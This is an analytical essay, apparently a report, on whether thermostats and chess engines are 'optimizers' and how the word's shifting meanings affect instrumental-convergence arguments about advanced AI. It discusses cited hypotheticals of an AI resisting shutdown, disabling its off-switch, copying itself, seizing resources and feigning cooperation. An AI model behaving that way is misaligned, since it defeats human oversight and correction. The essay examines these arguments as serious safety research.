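# Whether Thermostats and Chess Engines Are Optimizers, and What Follows for Arguments about Advanced AI

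## The question and why it matters

A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature by switching a heater on and off. A chess engine is a program that compares possible moves and plays well enough to beat every human. Both fit a loose definition of an *optimizer* as a system that brings about, or computes, outcomes that score high on some measure. Yet neither does anything to prevent being shut off, even if someone unplugs the thermostat in cold weather or closes the chess program when it is winning.

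The word matters because many arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from it. Stripped down, they run like this:

1. Advanced AI systems will be optimizers.
2. Optimizers gather resources and resist interference, including attempts to switch them off.
3. So advanced AI systems will gather resources and resist interference.

Published versions of the argument follow this outline fairly closely. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, has two premises: transformative AI (AI with very large effects on society) will be agentic, meaning that it acts in pursuit of goals, and agentic systems of that kind will seek power. The post adds that agency and power-seeking both come in degrees. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a longer version, which Thorstad (2026) sets out in order to criticize it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.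 Its six premises start with the claim that people will be able to build powerful agentic systems by 2070, include the step from having goals to seeking power in the middle, and end with the claims that such systems could permanently disempower humanity and that this would be an existential catastrophe.

### Instrumental convergence

That step rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different final goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI* retells an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a robot told to fetch a cup of coffee disables its own off-switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off.

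An *objective* is the measure used to score outcomes or options. For a thermostat, it is the gap between the room's temperature and the setting. A *world-model* is the part of a system that predicts the results of an action, such as the code in a chess engine that works out which position each move leads to. The *action space* is the set of actions a system can consider or take. A simple thermostat can only turn the heater on or off.

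The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early statement of the idea. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot which, without special precautions, will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk the same year and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He defined an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. A robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone switch it off scores very low on its objective, and the robot will act to prevent that. The argument that it will gather resources is similar. More space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and the goal of playing chess gives no weight to harm to other people.

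In his abstract, Omohundro calls these tendencies drives and says they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He is therefore claiming that a harmless goal does not by itself make a chess robot safe, not that a safe one is impossible. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the self-protection step to a single conditional about chess and the off-switch. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with it, while members of his lecture audiences had stood up red in the face to shout it down.

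Some of the disagreement may come from a difference between Omohundro's robot and the chess engine on a laptop. For his reasoning to work, the robot's world-model has to include the fact that it is a machine that people can switch off, and its action space has to include something it could do about that. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht research project Responsible Intelligent Systems, argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the game within which its designers defined it. It also grants that a program with options beyond the game could well find the tactics Omohundro describes. The two sides seem to disagree more about which machines are like his robot than about what such a robot would do.

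The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its best-known wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes self-preservation, protection of one's final goals from change, better reasoning, better technology, and resources. An agent that cared only about calculating the digits of pi would have a use for all of these. Bostrom adds that the agent must be intelligent enough to recognize that the means would help, and that the case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future.

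Thorstad points out that Bostrom's wording combines two claims, and that the first can be true without the second. The first is that certain means would help to achieve most goals. The second is that many agents will actually pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent can also seek some power, as anyone who draws a salary does, without seeking so much that humanity permanently loses control, and arguments for catastrophe depend on agents that seek that much.

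### How the word changes its meaning

This report distinguishes two senses of "optimizer". In the *weak sense*, an optimizer only has to get good results, or run a search, within the conditions it was built for. In the *strong sense*, an optimizer searches over open-ended actions to achieve a goal that it keeps across new situations, using a broad model of the world that includes the system itself. "Weak" describes how little the definition requires, not how well the system performs, so an unbeatable chess program can be an optimizer in only the weak sense.

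If "optimizer" has the weak sense in both premises, the claim that advanced AI will be an optimizer is easy to accept, because nearly any machine worth building gets good results at something. But the claim that optimizers resist interference then covers thermostats, which do not resist interference. With the strong sense in both premises, resistance becomes plausible, since Omohundro's robot can foresee being switched off and do something about it, as his reasoning requires. The claim that advanced AI will be an optimizer then becomes a forecast about the inner workings of machines that nobody has yet built, including how much of the world they will model and how steadily they will hold to a goal. That forecast may be a good one, but a reader should no longer accept it without argument.

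Accepting the first premise in the weak sense of "optimizer" and the second in the strong sense is equivocation. Each premise looks reasonable on its own, but the conclusion does not follow from the two together. The argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect that advanced systems will be optimizers in the strong sense, either because people will build them that way or because optimizers in the weak sense become optimizers in the strong sense as they improve.

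Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines three such reasons offered by people who worry about AI: systems that pursue goals are economically valuable, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and a system with conflicting preferences may be under pressure to make them consistent. She questions whether all three support the same conclusion, because "goal-directedness", the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour, is a vague notion. She argues that the kind that buyers or training methods favour may not be the kind that brings a drive to control everything. She thinks some of these gaps can probably be filled, but objects that the basic argument does not fill them.

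Skalse (2019), in *Two senses of "optimizer"*, found a shift of this sort within a single paragraph of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The paragraph is about software that only searches for solutions to problems its users set. Bostrom writes that if the search methods are sophisticated enough, the software may start to plan its own search, and might find a plan that begins with acquiring more computers and eliminating the people who could interrupt it. Skalse objects that the passage begins with a system that solves a computational problem and ends with one that pushes its surroundings in a particular direction, without explaining how the first becomes the second. A program that solves linear programs (problems of finding the best value of a weighted sum within fixed limits) might become enormously faster without ever trying to stop anyone from turning it off. Several readers replied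 that no computation is completely isolated from the machine that runs it, so there is no sharp line between the two kinds of system.

Skalse's distinction differs from the one between the weak and strong senses. A simple learning program that steers a marker through a simulated maze pushes its surroundings, the maze, in a direction, but meets only the weak requirement. Both distinctions help prevent the same mistake, which is assuming from a label that something has properties nobody has checked. In *Danger of suggestive terminology*, Turner repeats an old warning to programmers that calling a piece of code "goal" or "understand" is a common source of simple-minded thinking about what the code does.

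### No agreed definition

*Defining optimization*, by the research group Dovetail, acknowledges that there is no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, though people feel they know one when they see it. Dovetail treats this as a practical problem as well as a theoretical one because, in its view, the danger from powerful AI comes through its ability to optimize its environment strongly.

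Authors disagree about whether a thermostat is an optimizer. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reserve the word for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. By this definition, a chess engine is an optimizer but a thermostat is not. They add in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for their real concern, optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, thinks the restriction to search leaves out some powerful systems that steer by feedback. He would split the concept in two, though he admits he has no precise formal statement of the split. Dovetail leans toward a much wider usage that includes any system that settles into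 the same state from many starting points. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl would then seem to be an optimizer. The group reserves the word "agent" for the more interesting cases.

These papers define "optimizer" for different purposes, and none of them is wrong about thermostats. A definition that suits one purpose can be useless for judging whether a machine will resist having its power cut off.

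### The opposite mistake

The same looseness supports a comforting but mistaken argument that advanced AI will be harmless because thermostats and chess engines are optimizers and are harmless. It fails for the same reason as the alarming version. Thermostats are optimizers in the weak sense, so their behaviour doesn't establish what an optimizer in the strong sense would do.

The thermostat's harmless behavior doesn't count against instrumental convergence either. Bostrom states the thesis for sufficiently intelligent agents, and says that an agent without the technology to acquire resources easily may often find it not worth the effort. On his account, we should expect a simple device to be harmless. He also warns against reading too much into good behavior. His pi-calculating agent might cooperate with people for as long as cooperation yielded the most digits, and would stop as soon as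 it expected more digits from doing something else.

Grace is sceptical of the basic case for alarm, but she does not treat the thermostat as reassuring either. She puts it at one end of a spectrum, followed by a thermostat with a better method for adjusting the heat, then one that intelligently controls the windows. At the far end is a system that goes as far as buying research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Experience with ordinary thermostats gives little idea of where on this spectrum the danger starts, or of how far along it anybody will choose to go.

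### Six parts to examine

Since the single word hides so much, it is easier to ask about a system's working parts one at a time:

- Results: does the system reliably bring about, or compute, outcomes that score high on the objective?
- Feedback: does it sense how things are going and correct its course?
- Internal search: does it generate several options and score them before it acts?
- Reach of model and actions: how much of the world can it predict and affect, and does that include its own hardware and off-switch?
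- Transfer to new situations: does it remain effective when conditions differ from those for which its makers built or trained it?
- Constancy of goal: does it pursue the same objective across those situations, and take effective opportunities when they arise?

A system can have some of these without the rest. Skalse's linear-program solver searches very well but has no objective about anything outside its calculation. Demski suggests that a guided missile may combine feedback with a simple model of where its target is, yet steer by fixed formulas instead of comparing plans, though he is not sure how real missiles work. Grace imagines a household robot that consists only of a huge number of if-then rules: if in the hallway, move north; if in the kitchen with hands by the legs, raise them to the waist. With enough rules, it could tidy a house reliably. But no part of it searches for ways to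 tidy the house, so there is no reason to expect it to find a new way in a house that its rules do not fit.

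## Definitions that look only at results

Grace's robot, which follows a huge list of if-then rules, might leave a house as tidy as a robot that plans ahead, and someone who saw only the house could not tell which robot had tidied it. Several writers still define optimization by results, partly because an outsider can check results without examining the machine's inner workings. Such a definition also covers trees and teams of builders, which have no source code to read.

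### Optimization power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, put a number on results in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His method needs a set of possible outcomes and an objective that ranks them. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system reached and divides by the number of all possible outcomes. That fraction is the size of the target the system hit. *Optimization power* is the fraction's logarithm to base 2, with the sign reversed:

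> optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached ÷ all possible outcomes)

Optimization is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An outcome that only one random try in a million would match measures 19.9 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the calculation uses probabilities instead of counts. *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) gives the example of three coin flips where more heads is better. Three heads is one of eight equally likely sequences, which makes 3 bits. Two heads is only 1 bit, because four of the eight sequences have at least two heads.

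Suppose a room could be at any temperature in a 40-degree range, all equally likely, and a thermostat keeps it within half a degree of the setting. That 1-degree band is a fortieth of the range, so the thermostat scores −log₂(1/40), or about 5.3 bits. Now suppose a chess engine has 30 legal moves and finds the only one that wins. It scores −log₂(1/30), or about 4.9 bits. By this measure, the thermostat has done slightly more optimizing than the engine.

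The engine scores higher than the thermostat over a whole game, because the bits from successive choices add up. If it finds the only winning move among 30 on each of 40 turns, it scores about 196 bits. But the thermostat's total also grows if one checks the room every hour. Twenty-four readings would come to about 128 bits if they were independent. The right figure is lower, because a room that is warm at noon is usually still warm at one o'clock. Yudkowsky points out a similar choice about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. One can count the program once, as its programmers' achievement, or count the optimization in every game it plays. The second total keeps rising even though the program gets no better at chess.

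The figures depend just as much on what one treats as possible, and on how likely each possibility was beforehand:

| Result | Possibilities and their assumed chances | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room within half a degree of the setting | 40-degree range, all equally likely | 1/40 | 5.3 |
| The same | 10-degree range, all equally likely | 1/10 | 3.3 |
| The same | Mild day, when the unheated room would be in the band half the time | 1/2 | 1.0 |
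| The only winning move | 30 legal moves | 1/30 | 4.9 |
| The same | 4,032 ways to go from one square to another, legal or not | 1/4,032 | 12.0 |
| The only winning move, 40 times running | 30 legal moves each turn | 1/30⁴⁰ | 196 |
| A won game | Win, draw and loss equally likely | 1/3 | 1.6 |
| The same | Equal opponent, no draws | 1/2 | 1.0 |

Every row is correct, but the same victory can count as 1 bit or 196. Altair accepts that there is not always an objective way to choose what to compare an outcome with. His example is a rocket that carries samples home from an imaginary planet. One could compare its arrival on Earth with its being anywhere in the space between the two planets, or only with the orbits its fuel allows. The more one assumes about the rocket beforehand, the less surprising its arrival is and the fewer bits it counts for. *How to measure optimisation power* similarly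 objects that the standard explanation of the measure leaves unclear exactly what "a million random tries" means.

Assigning every outcome an equal chance makes calculation easy but is hard to defend. A more natural comparison is with what would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this comparison using a default distribution, which describes what one expects if nobody acts or if somebody takes a standard action. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox*, Altair describes a related tool, counterfactual optimization, for systems that would have moved up the ranking by default. With such a baseline, a thermostat scores many bits in January and almost none in a mild May, even though its mechanism is the same.

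Even with a fixed baseline, the score does not show how a program reached its result. A reader of Yudkowsky's post compared a program that climbs a single hill with one that finds the highest peak among many. If an equally small share of each landscape lies as high as the point the program finds, the two programs get the same score, though the second task seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the reader was asking about effort, which the score was not meant to measure. He also said that he defines intelligence as *efficient* optimization *across* domains, not as bits scored in an arbitrary one, so a high score at chess alone is no evidence of it.

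### Flint's optimizing systems

Yudkowsky's measure is based on how unlikely an outcome was. *The ground of optimization* (2020), by the researcher Alex Flint, focuses on what a system does when someone interferes with it on the way to an outcome. Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. If someone overwrites the guess with another number while the program runs, it will still arrive at the same answer. Most programs crash or give a wrong result after such a change.

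Flint generalizes from this to physical systems of every kind. An *optimizing system* tends to move toward a small set of configurations, the *target set*, from any starting point in a larger set, the *basin of attraction*, and it continues to do so despite disturbances. He then describes such systems along further dimensions:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
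- *Duality* is how far one can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. A robot moving a vase separates easily, but a growing tree does not.
- *Retargetability* is whether a tiny physical change would leave the system just as robust but aim it at a different target.

A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. The basin is the whole valley, the target is the bottom, and the ball gets there even if someone nudges it on the way. It would not get there if someone turned it into a cube, and no tiny change would make it roll to a different spot. Flint then adds a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, and which can lift the ball over a barrier if someone builds one across the slope. He calls the ball alone a weak case of optimization and the ball with the robot a stronger one, with no sharp line between them. The robot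 also adds a weakness, since a single wrong bit in its memory might disable it or make it send the ball to the top of the hill.

Billiard balls rolling around a table fail the definition. If someone moves one of them, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite without thrusters fails too, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

Flint mentions a heat regulator only in passing, but his definition fits a thermostat if the system is the whole heated room. The target is the band around the setting, and the basin is every temperature from which the heater and the weather can bring the room back. The room will recover if someone opens a window for ten minutes, but not if the night is too cold for the heater or someone cuts the wire to the sensor. A thermostat is also easier to retarget than the ball in the valley, because it has a dial, and a small turn sends the room toward a different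 temperature.

Flint does not discuss chess. A chess engine cannot move wooden pieces, so the system has to include the board, the opponent and an operator who plays the engine's moves. Its target is any position in which the engine's side has given checkmate, and its basin is every position from which the engine would beat that opponent. If someone takes one of the engine's pawns off the board between moves and the operator enters the new position, the engine will look for a win from there, and it will still find one if its advantage is large enough. Reversing the sign of the engine's scores would retarget it, so that it played to lose.

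If a cat knocks the pieces onto the floor, however, the system can restore the game only because it includes the operator. Flint's definition applies to the whole system, and he warns against asking which component is "really" the optimizer. That advice is sensible for describing a chess match, but it doesn't help much with questions about the engine itself, such as whether it would do anything if the operator reached for the power switch.

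A reviewer whose critique was published with Flint's essay objects that the definition adds little to the older mathematical idea of an *attractor*, a set of states toward which a system settles. The reviewer's larger complaint is that the definition leaves out learning. In the reviewer's view, an agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, "optimization risks" would have to include runaway global warming and pandemics, since bacteria optimize for infection. Flint distinguishes goal-directed agents from the larger class of optimizing systems, but the reviewer says he never explains the difference.

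### The bottle cap

The best-known objection to defining optimization by results is that the definition would count a bottle cap as an optimizer. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2018) considers the idea that a system optimizes an objective if the objective scores much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. A cap keeps in water that would otherwise evaporate or spill, so by this test it optimizes for keeping water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is plainly just a rigid object that some optimizer designed for that purpose. He credits the example to Abram Demski.

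The bare formula for optimization power gives the bottle cap an absurdly high score. If a half-litre bottle is in a cupboard with a thousand times its volume, and the baseline assumes that each water molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the cupboard, then keeping one molecule inside the bottle scores about 10 bits. Half a litre of water contains about 1.7 × 10²⁵ molecules, so the cap scores more than 10²⁶ bits, compared with 196 for the chess game.

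Flint can exclude the bottle cap because the water starts in the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. He can also exclude it because nothing brings a molecule back if someone moves it outside. *Defining optimization* still lists the capped bottle as a difficult case, because a very small change to a system can greatly shrink the range of its future states without adding anything people would call an optimizer.

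Filan's second example is his own liver. If it failed, he could not work and his bank balance would be much lower, and it is hard to think of anything else the liver could do to raise the balance much further. Yet it seems wrong to say the liver is optimizing his bank balance. He thinks this is the better counterexample because a liver, unlike a bottle cap, is too complicated to dismiss with a short description. Flint replies that the person and the surrounding economy do form an optimizing system, but asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether a car's fuel pump is its true "engine of locomotion".

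Comparing a system with its absence can also miss real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan constructs optimizers that make no difference to the result. He borrows a kind of thought experiment that philosophers use to argue that people can be responsible for an act even if they could not have done otherwise. For example, a house might have two thermostats, with the second taking over only if the first fails. Removing the first would leave the temperature unchanged, even though the first had been controlling it.

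### Objectives chosen after the fact

Bottle caps at least keep water in, which people want. A more general problem is that the formula allows any objective. If someone unplugs the thermostat and the room settles at 7 degrees, the room scores the same 5.3 bits as before when the objective is to be close to 7 degrees. A program that plays random legal chess moves scores 196 bits over 40 turns if the objective is to play exactly the moves it played.

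The AI researcher Rohin Shah generalized this point in 2018. For any system, one can write an objective that awards 1 point for each action the system in fact takes in its circumstances and 0 for any other, so the system gets a perfect score whatever it does. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly says that for any history of behaviour, there could be an objective that ranks it above all others. Shah was answering people who argued that a highly capable AI will look like a maximizer of some objective and is therefore dangerous. If every system maximizes some objective, we learn nothing about an AI by saying that it looks like a maximizer. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts his logic but argues that he overlooks a connection between having consistent preferences and pursuing goals.

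Dovetail doesn't see this as a serious threat to a definition, but expects a good definition to explain it. People have made several attempts, and these don't all exclude the same things.

### What the repairs exclude

Yudkowsky saw the problem in his original post, where he asks how we know that no mind wanted the exact random-looking sequence produced by 30 coin flips. He answers that we should attribute a goal to a system only if stating what it wants and how capable it is adds less to the length of a description than it saves by making later events easier to predict. Nor should we attribute a goal if a better description does without one, as with a coin that always lands heads.

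This test excludes random coins, and Filan concedes that it excludes the bottle cap, since "rigid object of a certain shape" describes a cap well. The thermostat is a borderline case. "Keeps the room at 20 degrees" is hardly shorter than "turns the heater on when the room is too cold", but it lets someone predict the temperature without knowing when people will open the windows. The chess engine passes easily, at least for an ordinary spectator, who can expect it to win but cannot guess its moves.

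Yudkowsky acknowledges that his criterion depends on what an observer can predict, so a powerful enough mind might not need the idea of goals even to describe a human being. Filan objects that the criterion fails for anyone who has the program's source code and can calculate what it will do. A chess engine might then stop being an optimizer to its programmers once they had a fast enough computer. This dependence on the observer is odd if the purpose is to find out whether a machine is dangerous.

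In *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023), Altair replies to the problem of after-the-fact objectives with probability theory, again using a coin. A fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row about one time in a million, exactly as often as it produces any other sequence of 20 flips. People who see 20 heads still conclude that the coin is rigged, because they have another explanation in mind that makes 20 heads certain. If one coin in a thousand always lands heads and the rest are fair, then after 20 heads the odds are about 1,050 to 1 that the coin is rigged.

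One can imagine a coin rigged to produce any particular patternless sequence, but there are over a million possible sequences of 20 flips, each with its own rigged coin. If the one-in-a-thousand chance of rigging is spread evenly over these coins, each is so improbable beforehand that the odds stay at 999 to 1 in favour of a fair coin. The same reasoning applies to an objective made up to fit whatever a system happened to do. Altair treats explanations that a short computer program can express as more probable beforehand. This is the idea behind *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. The binary digits of pi would look random to most people, but a short program can produce them.

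Altair's method rules out the random chess player, whose "objective" would be a list of 40 unrelated moves. It helps less with the cold room, because 7 degrees is as simple a target as 20. It also doesn't exclude the ball in the valley, which both Altair and Dovetail count as a case of optimization. The method is difficult to apply in practice, because no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case. A surprising result is also not always evidence of an optimizer. A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that if every optimizer one might meet would achieve at least 100 bits, then an outcome of 10 bits is evidence that no optimizer produced it.

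Another repair directly penalizes complicated objectives. In the discussion of Filan's post, one reader suggested describing the liver as an optimizer of health, because it affects a bank balance by affecting health. The reader saw that this needs a penalty for complexity, since otherwise the most accurate objective for anything would be to have exactly the physical effects it has. The penalty rules out Shah's all-purpose objective when the behaviour is complicated and patternless, because writing the objective down takes as long as listing the behaviour. It does not rule out such an objective when the behaviour is simple. For a rock that stays where it is, the objective is very short, and the rock scores perfectly on it. The reader also thought that simplicity might depend on who is judging, since a medical scientist may find a detailed account of the liver's chemistry simple enough to prefer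 it to "health".

Requiring retargetability would exclude the rock and the cold room. Turning the dial on the unplugged thermostat has no effect on the room, so 7 degrees was never a target in the way that 20 was. No small change to a rock, a bottle cap or a ball in a valley would make it reach a different result just as reliably. The thermostat and the chess engine are both retargetable. Flint uses retargetability to describe optimizing systems but does not require it, for a good reason. Changing the shape of a tree's leaves would mean altering the genes in all its cells at once, yet a tree can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base, which no machine he knew of could do. How easily someone could redirect a system is therefore a separate question from how hard it is to stop.

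Another proposal is to vary a system's surroundings and see whether it still achieves the same result. Another of Filan's readers imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms that aims to stay on its bottle. It would behave just like an ordinary cap if left alone on a shelf, but only the superintelligent cap would stay on if people seriously tried to remove it. Altair also suggests checking whether a process continues to raise its objective in other environments.

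This definition comes closer to what people fear from advanced AI than any measure in bits, but it also excludes more systems. An ordinary thermostat connected to an air conditioner instead of a heater will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. A chess engine can handle an enormous number of positions, but if someone changes how the knight moves without changing the program, it will keep planning moves that are no longer legal. Someone still has to choose how many environments a system must handle to count as an optimizer, and testing a powerful system in hostile surroundings requires running it there.

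Filan wanted a definition that someone could check against a program before switching it on, so he thought it should refer to the algorithm inside. He worried that someone might train a neural network to control something without realizing that it had begun to optimize for a different measure, one that had so far correlated with the intended one. He counts gradient ascent, a method that improves a solution by small steps, as optimization because he can see from the procedure that each step raises the objective a little. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet produced a general definition of this kind.

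## The thermostat as feedback without search

Filan wanted a definition that refers to the algorithm inside a system. An ordinary thermostat's algorithm is short enough to write out in full. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, describes a simple one that switches the heat a degree above and a degree below the setting. If someone sets it to 20 degrees, it works like this:

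1. A sensor, such as a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, responds to the temperature of the air around it.
2. If the reading falls to 19 degrees, a switch closes and the heater starts.
3. If the reading rises to 21 degrees, the switch opens and the heater stops.
4. Anywhere in between, the switch stays as it was.

Engineers call the setting the *set point* and the two-degree gap the *dead band*. Without the gap, every small draught would turn the heater on or off. The position of the switch is the device's only memory. At 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm.

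The thermostat has feedback, because the heater changes the temperature and the temperature controls the switch. It has no internal search, because it never predicts what would happen with the heater on and with it off in order to choose the better result.

Finer controllers vary the heater's power instead of switching between full power and none. Many use the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) formula, which calculates the power from the error, meaning the set point minus the reading:

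> u(t) = Kₚ·e(t) + Kᵢ·∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds + K_d·de(t)/dt

In this equation, u is the heater's power, e is the error, t is time, and the K's are constants an engineer chooses. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated past error, and the third to how fast the error is changing.

Suppose it is 5 degrees outside, and each degree of difference between indoors and outdoors takes 2% of the heater's full power to maintain. Holding the room at 20 degrees then takes 30%. If the controller has only the first term, and gives 10% of full power per degree of error, the room settles at 17.5 degrees. The error of 2.5 degrees produces 25% power, which equals the heat the room loses at that temperature. The second term removes the shortfall because it keeps growing as long as the room is too cold. The third term cuts the power while the room is warming quickly, which helps keep the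 temperature from rising past 20.

The PID formula reflects both past readings and, through its third term, where the temperature is heading. But it still computes a single number from the readings, without comparing it with any alternative.

### A lamp beside the sensor

Suppose a lamp next to the thermostat keeps the sensor 4 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The heater now stops when the room reaches 17 degrees and starts again at 15. The people in the room are cold, but the thermostat doesn't correct for this because its reading still moves between 19 and 21. A PID controller would do no better, since it would hold the reading at exactly 20 and therefore the room at 16.

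People want a warm room, but the thermostat tracks a reading that normally rises and falls with the room's temperature. It has no model of the room that would let it attribute a high reading to a nearby lamp. McCarthy's draft article *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) quotes a real example from the instructions for an electric blanket. They warned customers that if they put the control on a radiator, it would "think" the whole room was hot and let the bed get too cold.

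A heater twice as strong would still stop when the reading reached 21, but it would warm the room faster and cope with nights that were too cold for the old heater. Under definitions based only on results, the heated room would be a more powerful optimizing system, although nobody had changed the switch. The size of an effect is therefore poor evidence of what produces it. In an online argument about the phrase "powerful optimization process", one participant remarked that something that optimizes very powerfully might be intelligent, or might be a thermostat with a high-powered heater and a PID controller.

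### The case for calling it purposive

The idea that feedback amounts to purpose came from military research. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between the current state and a goal.

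Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by what an outside observer can see, ignoring internal structure. They call behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a goal. By this standard, a torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose of its own, but a clock doesn't, even though its maker had one, because the clock doesn't work toward a final state. They reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that is corrected along the way according to how far it still is from the goal. A snake's strike doesn't qualify because it is too fast for the snake to adjust once it has begun.

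"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not use a thermostat as an example, but a thermostat clearly belongs with the amoeba in its classification. An amoeba follows a source without predicting its path, whereas a cat runs toward where the mouse is about to be. The paper also describes how feedback can fail. A machine that overcorrects will swing further each time until it misses its target, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water while lifting it to the mouth.

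Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a car chasing a man down a road has a human driver or a mechanical guidance system. On an open road it may make none. But if the man climbs over a wall, the driver can get out and follow him, while the guidance system can only steer. An observer who had seen only the open road could not predict this difference.

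McCarthy goes further and ascribes beliefs to the thermostat. In his account, it can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and its one goal is that the room should be OK. He admits that nobody needs this vocabulary to understand a thermostat, and that he proposes it partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy. He justifies it by noting that thermostats measure temperature by different mechanisms but have much the same pattern of beliefs and goal. He also prefers to ascribe only as many beliefs as are needed to account for behaviour, so he ascribes none to a stone that does nothing.

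Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat can help people diagnose faults. When it was too hot upstairs in McCarthy's house, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was cold there, or whether the furnace's thermostat was mistaken about the water. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, and McCarthy saw no reason to ascribe any knowledge of this to the system. The vocabulary is more useful for more complicated controllers. In his 1983 draft, McCarthy imagines one that recognizes each member of a family and adjusts the heat to suit whoever is in the room. Someone who finds the room too hot might suspect, without knowing how the controller works, that it has confused him with Grandpa.

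McCarthy does not ascribe to the thermostat any opinion about whether the heat is on, any beliefs about its own beliefs, or the belief that it is a thermostat. So one can accept his whole account of the thermostat's beliefs without crediting it with the knowledge of itself and its off-switch that Omohundro's argument requires.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* gives a general account of when such descriptions are appropriate. To take the *intentional stance* toward something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. The alternatives are to predict its behaviour from physics or from what its designers built it to do. Dennett holds that to be a believer is just to be a system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts.

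This standard risks including everything. Dennett raises the problem using the lectern in front of him, which one could describe as wanting to stay at the centre of the civilized world and believing that it is already there. He excludes the lectern because this description predicts nothing that people didn't already know. The thermostat is a harder case because the intentional stance helps someone who doesn't know how the device works, though an engineer can predict its behaviour without it.

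That seems to make belief depend on how clever the observer is. Dennett considers Martians who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, and so would see people the way engineers see thermostats. He replies that the Martians would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and tones of voice, and the market will respond in the same way. Only a description in terms of beliefs and desires shows what these different ways of placing the order have in common.

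For Dennett, a thermostat differs from a person in how tightly each is connected to its surroundings. Nothing inside a thermostat is specifically about heat, so with a different sensor and output, the same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If engineers gave it eyes that could recognize shivering people, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, it would fit fewer and fewer other jobs, and its internal states would have a more definite meaning. Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which such a device begins to represent the world. He adds that the differences of degree are so great that understanding a simple system gives very little basis for understanding a complex one. That warning applies to any conclusion about advanced AI drawn from a thermostat, whether reassuring or alarming.

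### The case against

The philosopher John Searle thought this approach absurd. In a passage that Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he says his favourite exaggerated claim about computers is McCarthy's claim that even thermostats can have beliefs. He says he once asked McCarthy what beliefs his own thermostat had, and McCarthy listed the same three. Searle's best-known argument on the subject, the Chinese room, describes a person who knows no Chinese but produces sensible Chinese replies by following a book of rules. Searle concludes that a computer following rules does not understand anything either. McCarthy answered that the set of rules understands Chinese even though the person does not.

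*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* is more sympathetic to Dennett but asks for a better justification. An explanation in terms of thoughts and wants should group together behaviours that a chemical explanation would treat as unrelated. A hungry animal may dig, climb or wait by a hole, and hunger explains all three. A single thermostat does badly on this test because it has only one way to warm a room and the same physical cause triggers it each time. McCarthy can point to the variety of thermostats, but the description "regulates temperature" already covers all of them without mentioning beliefs.

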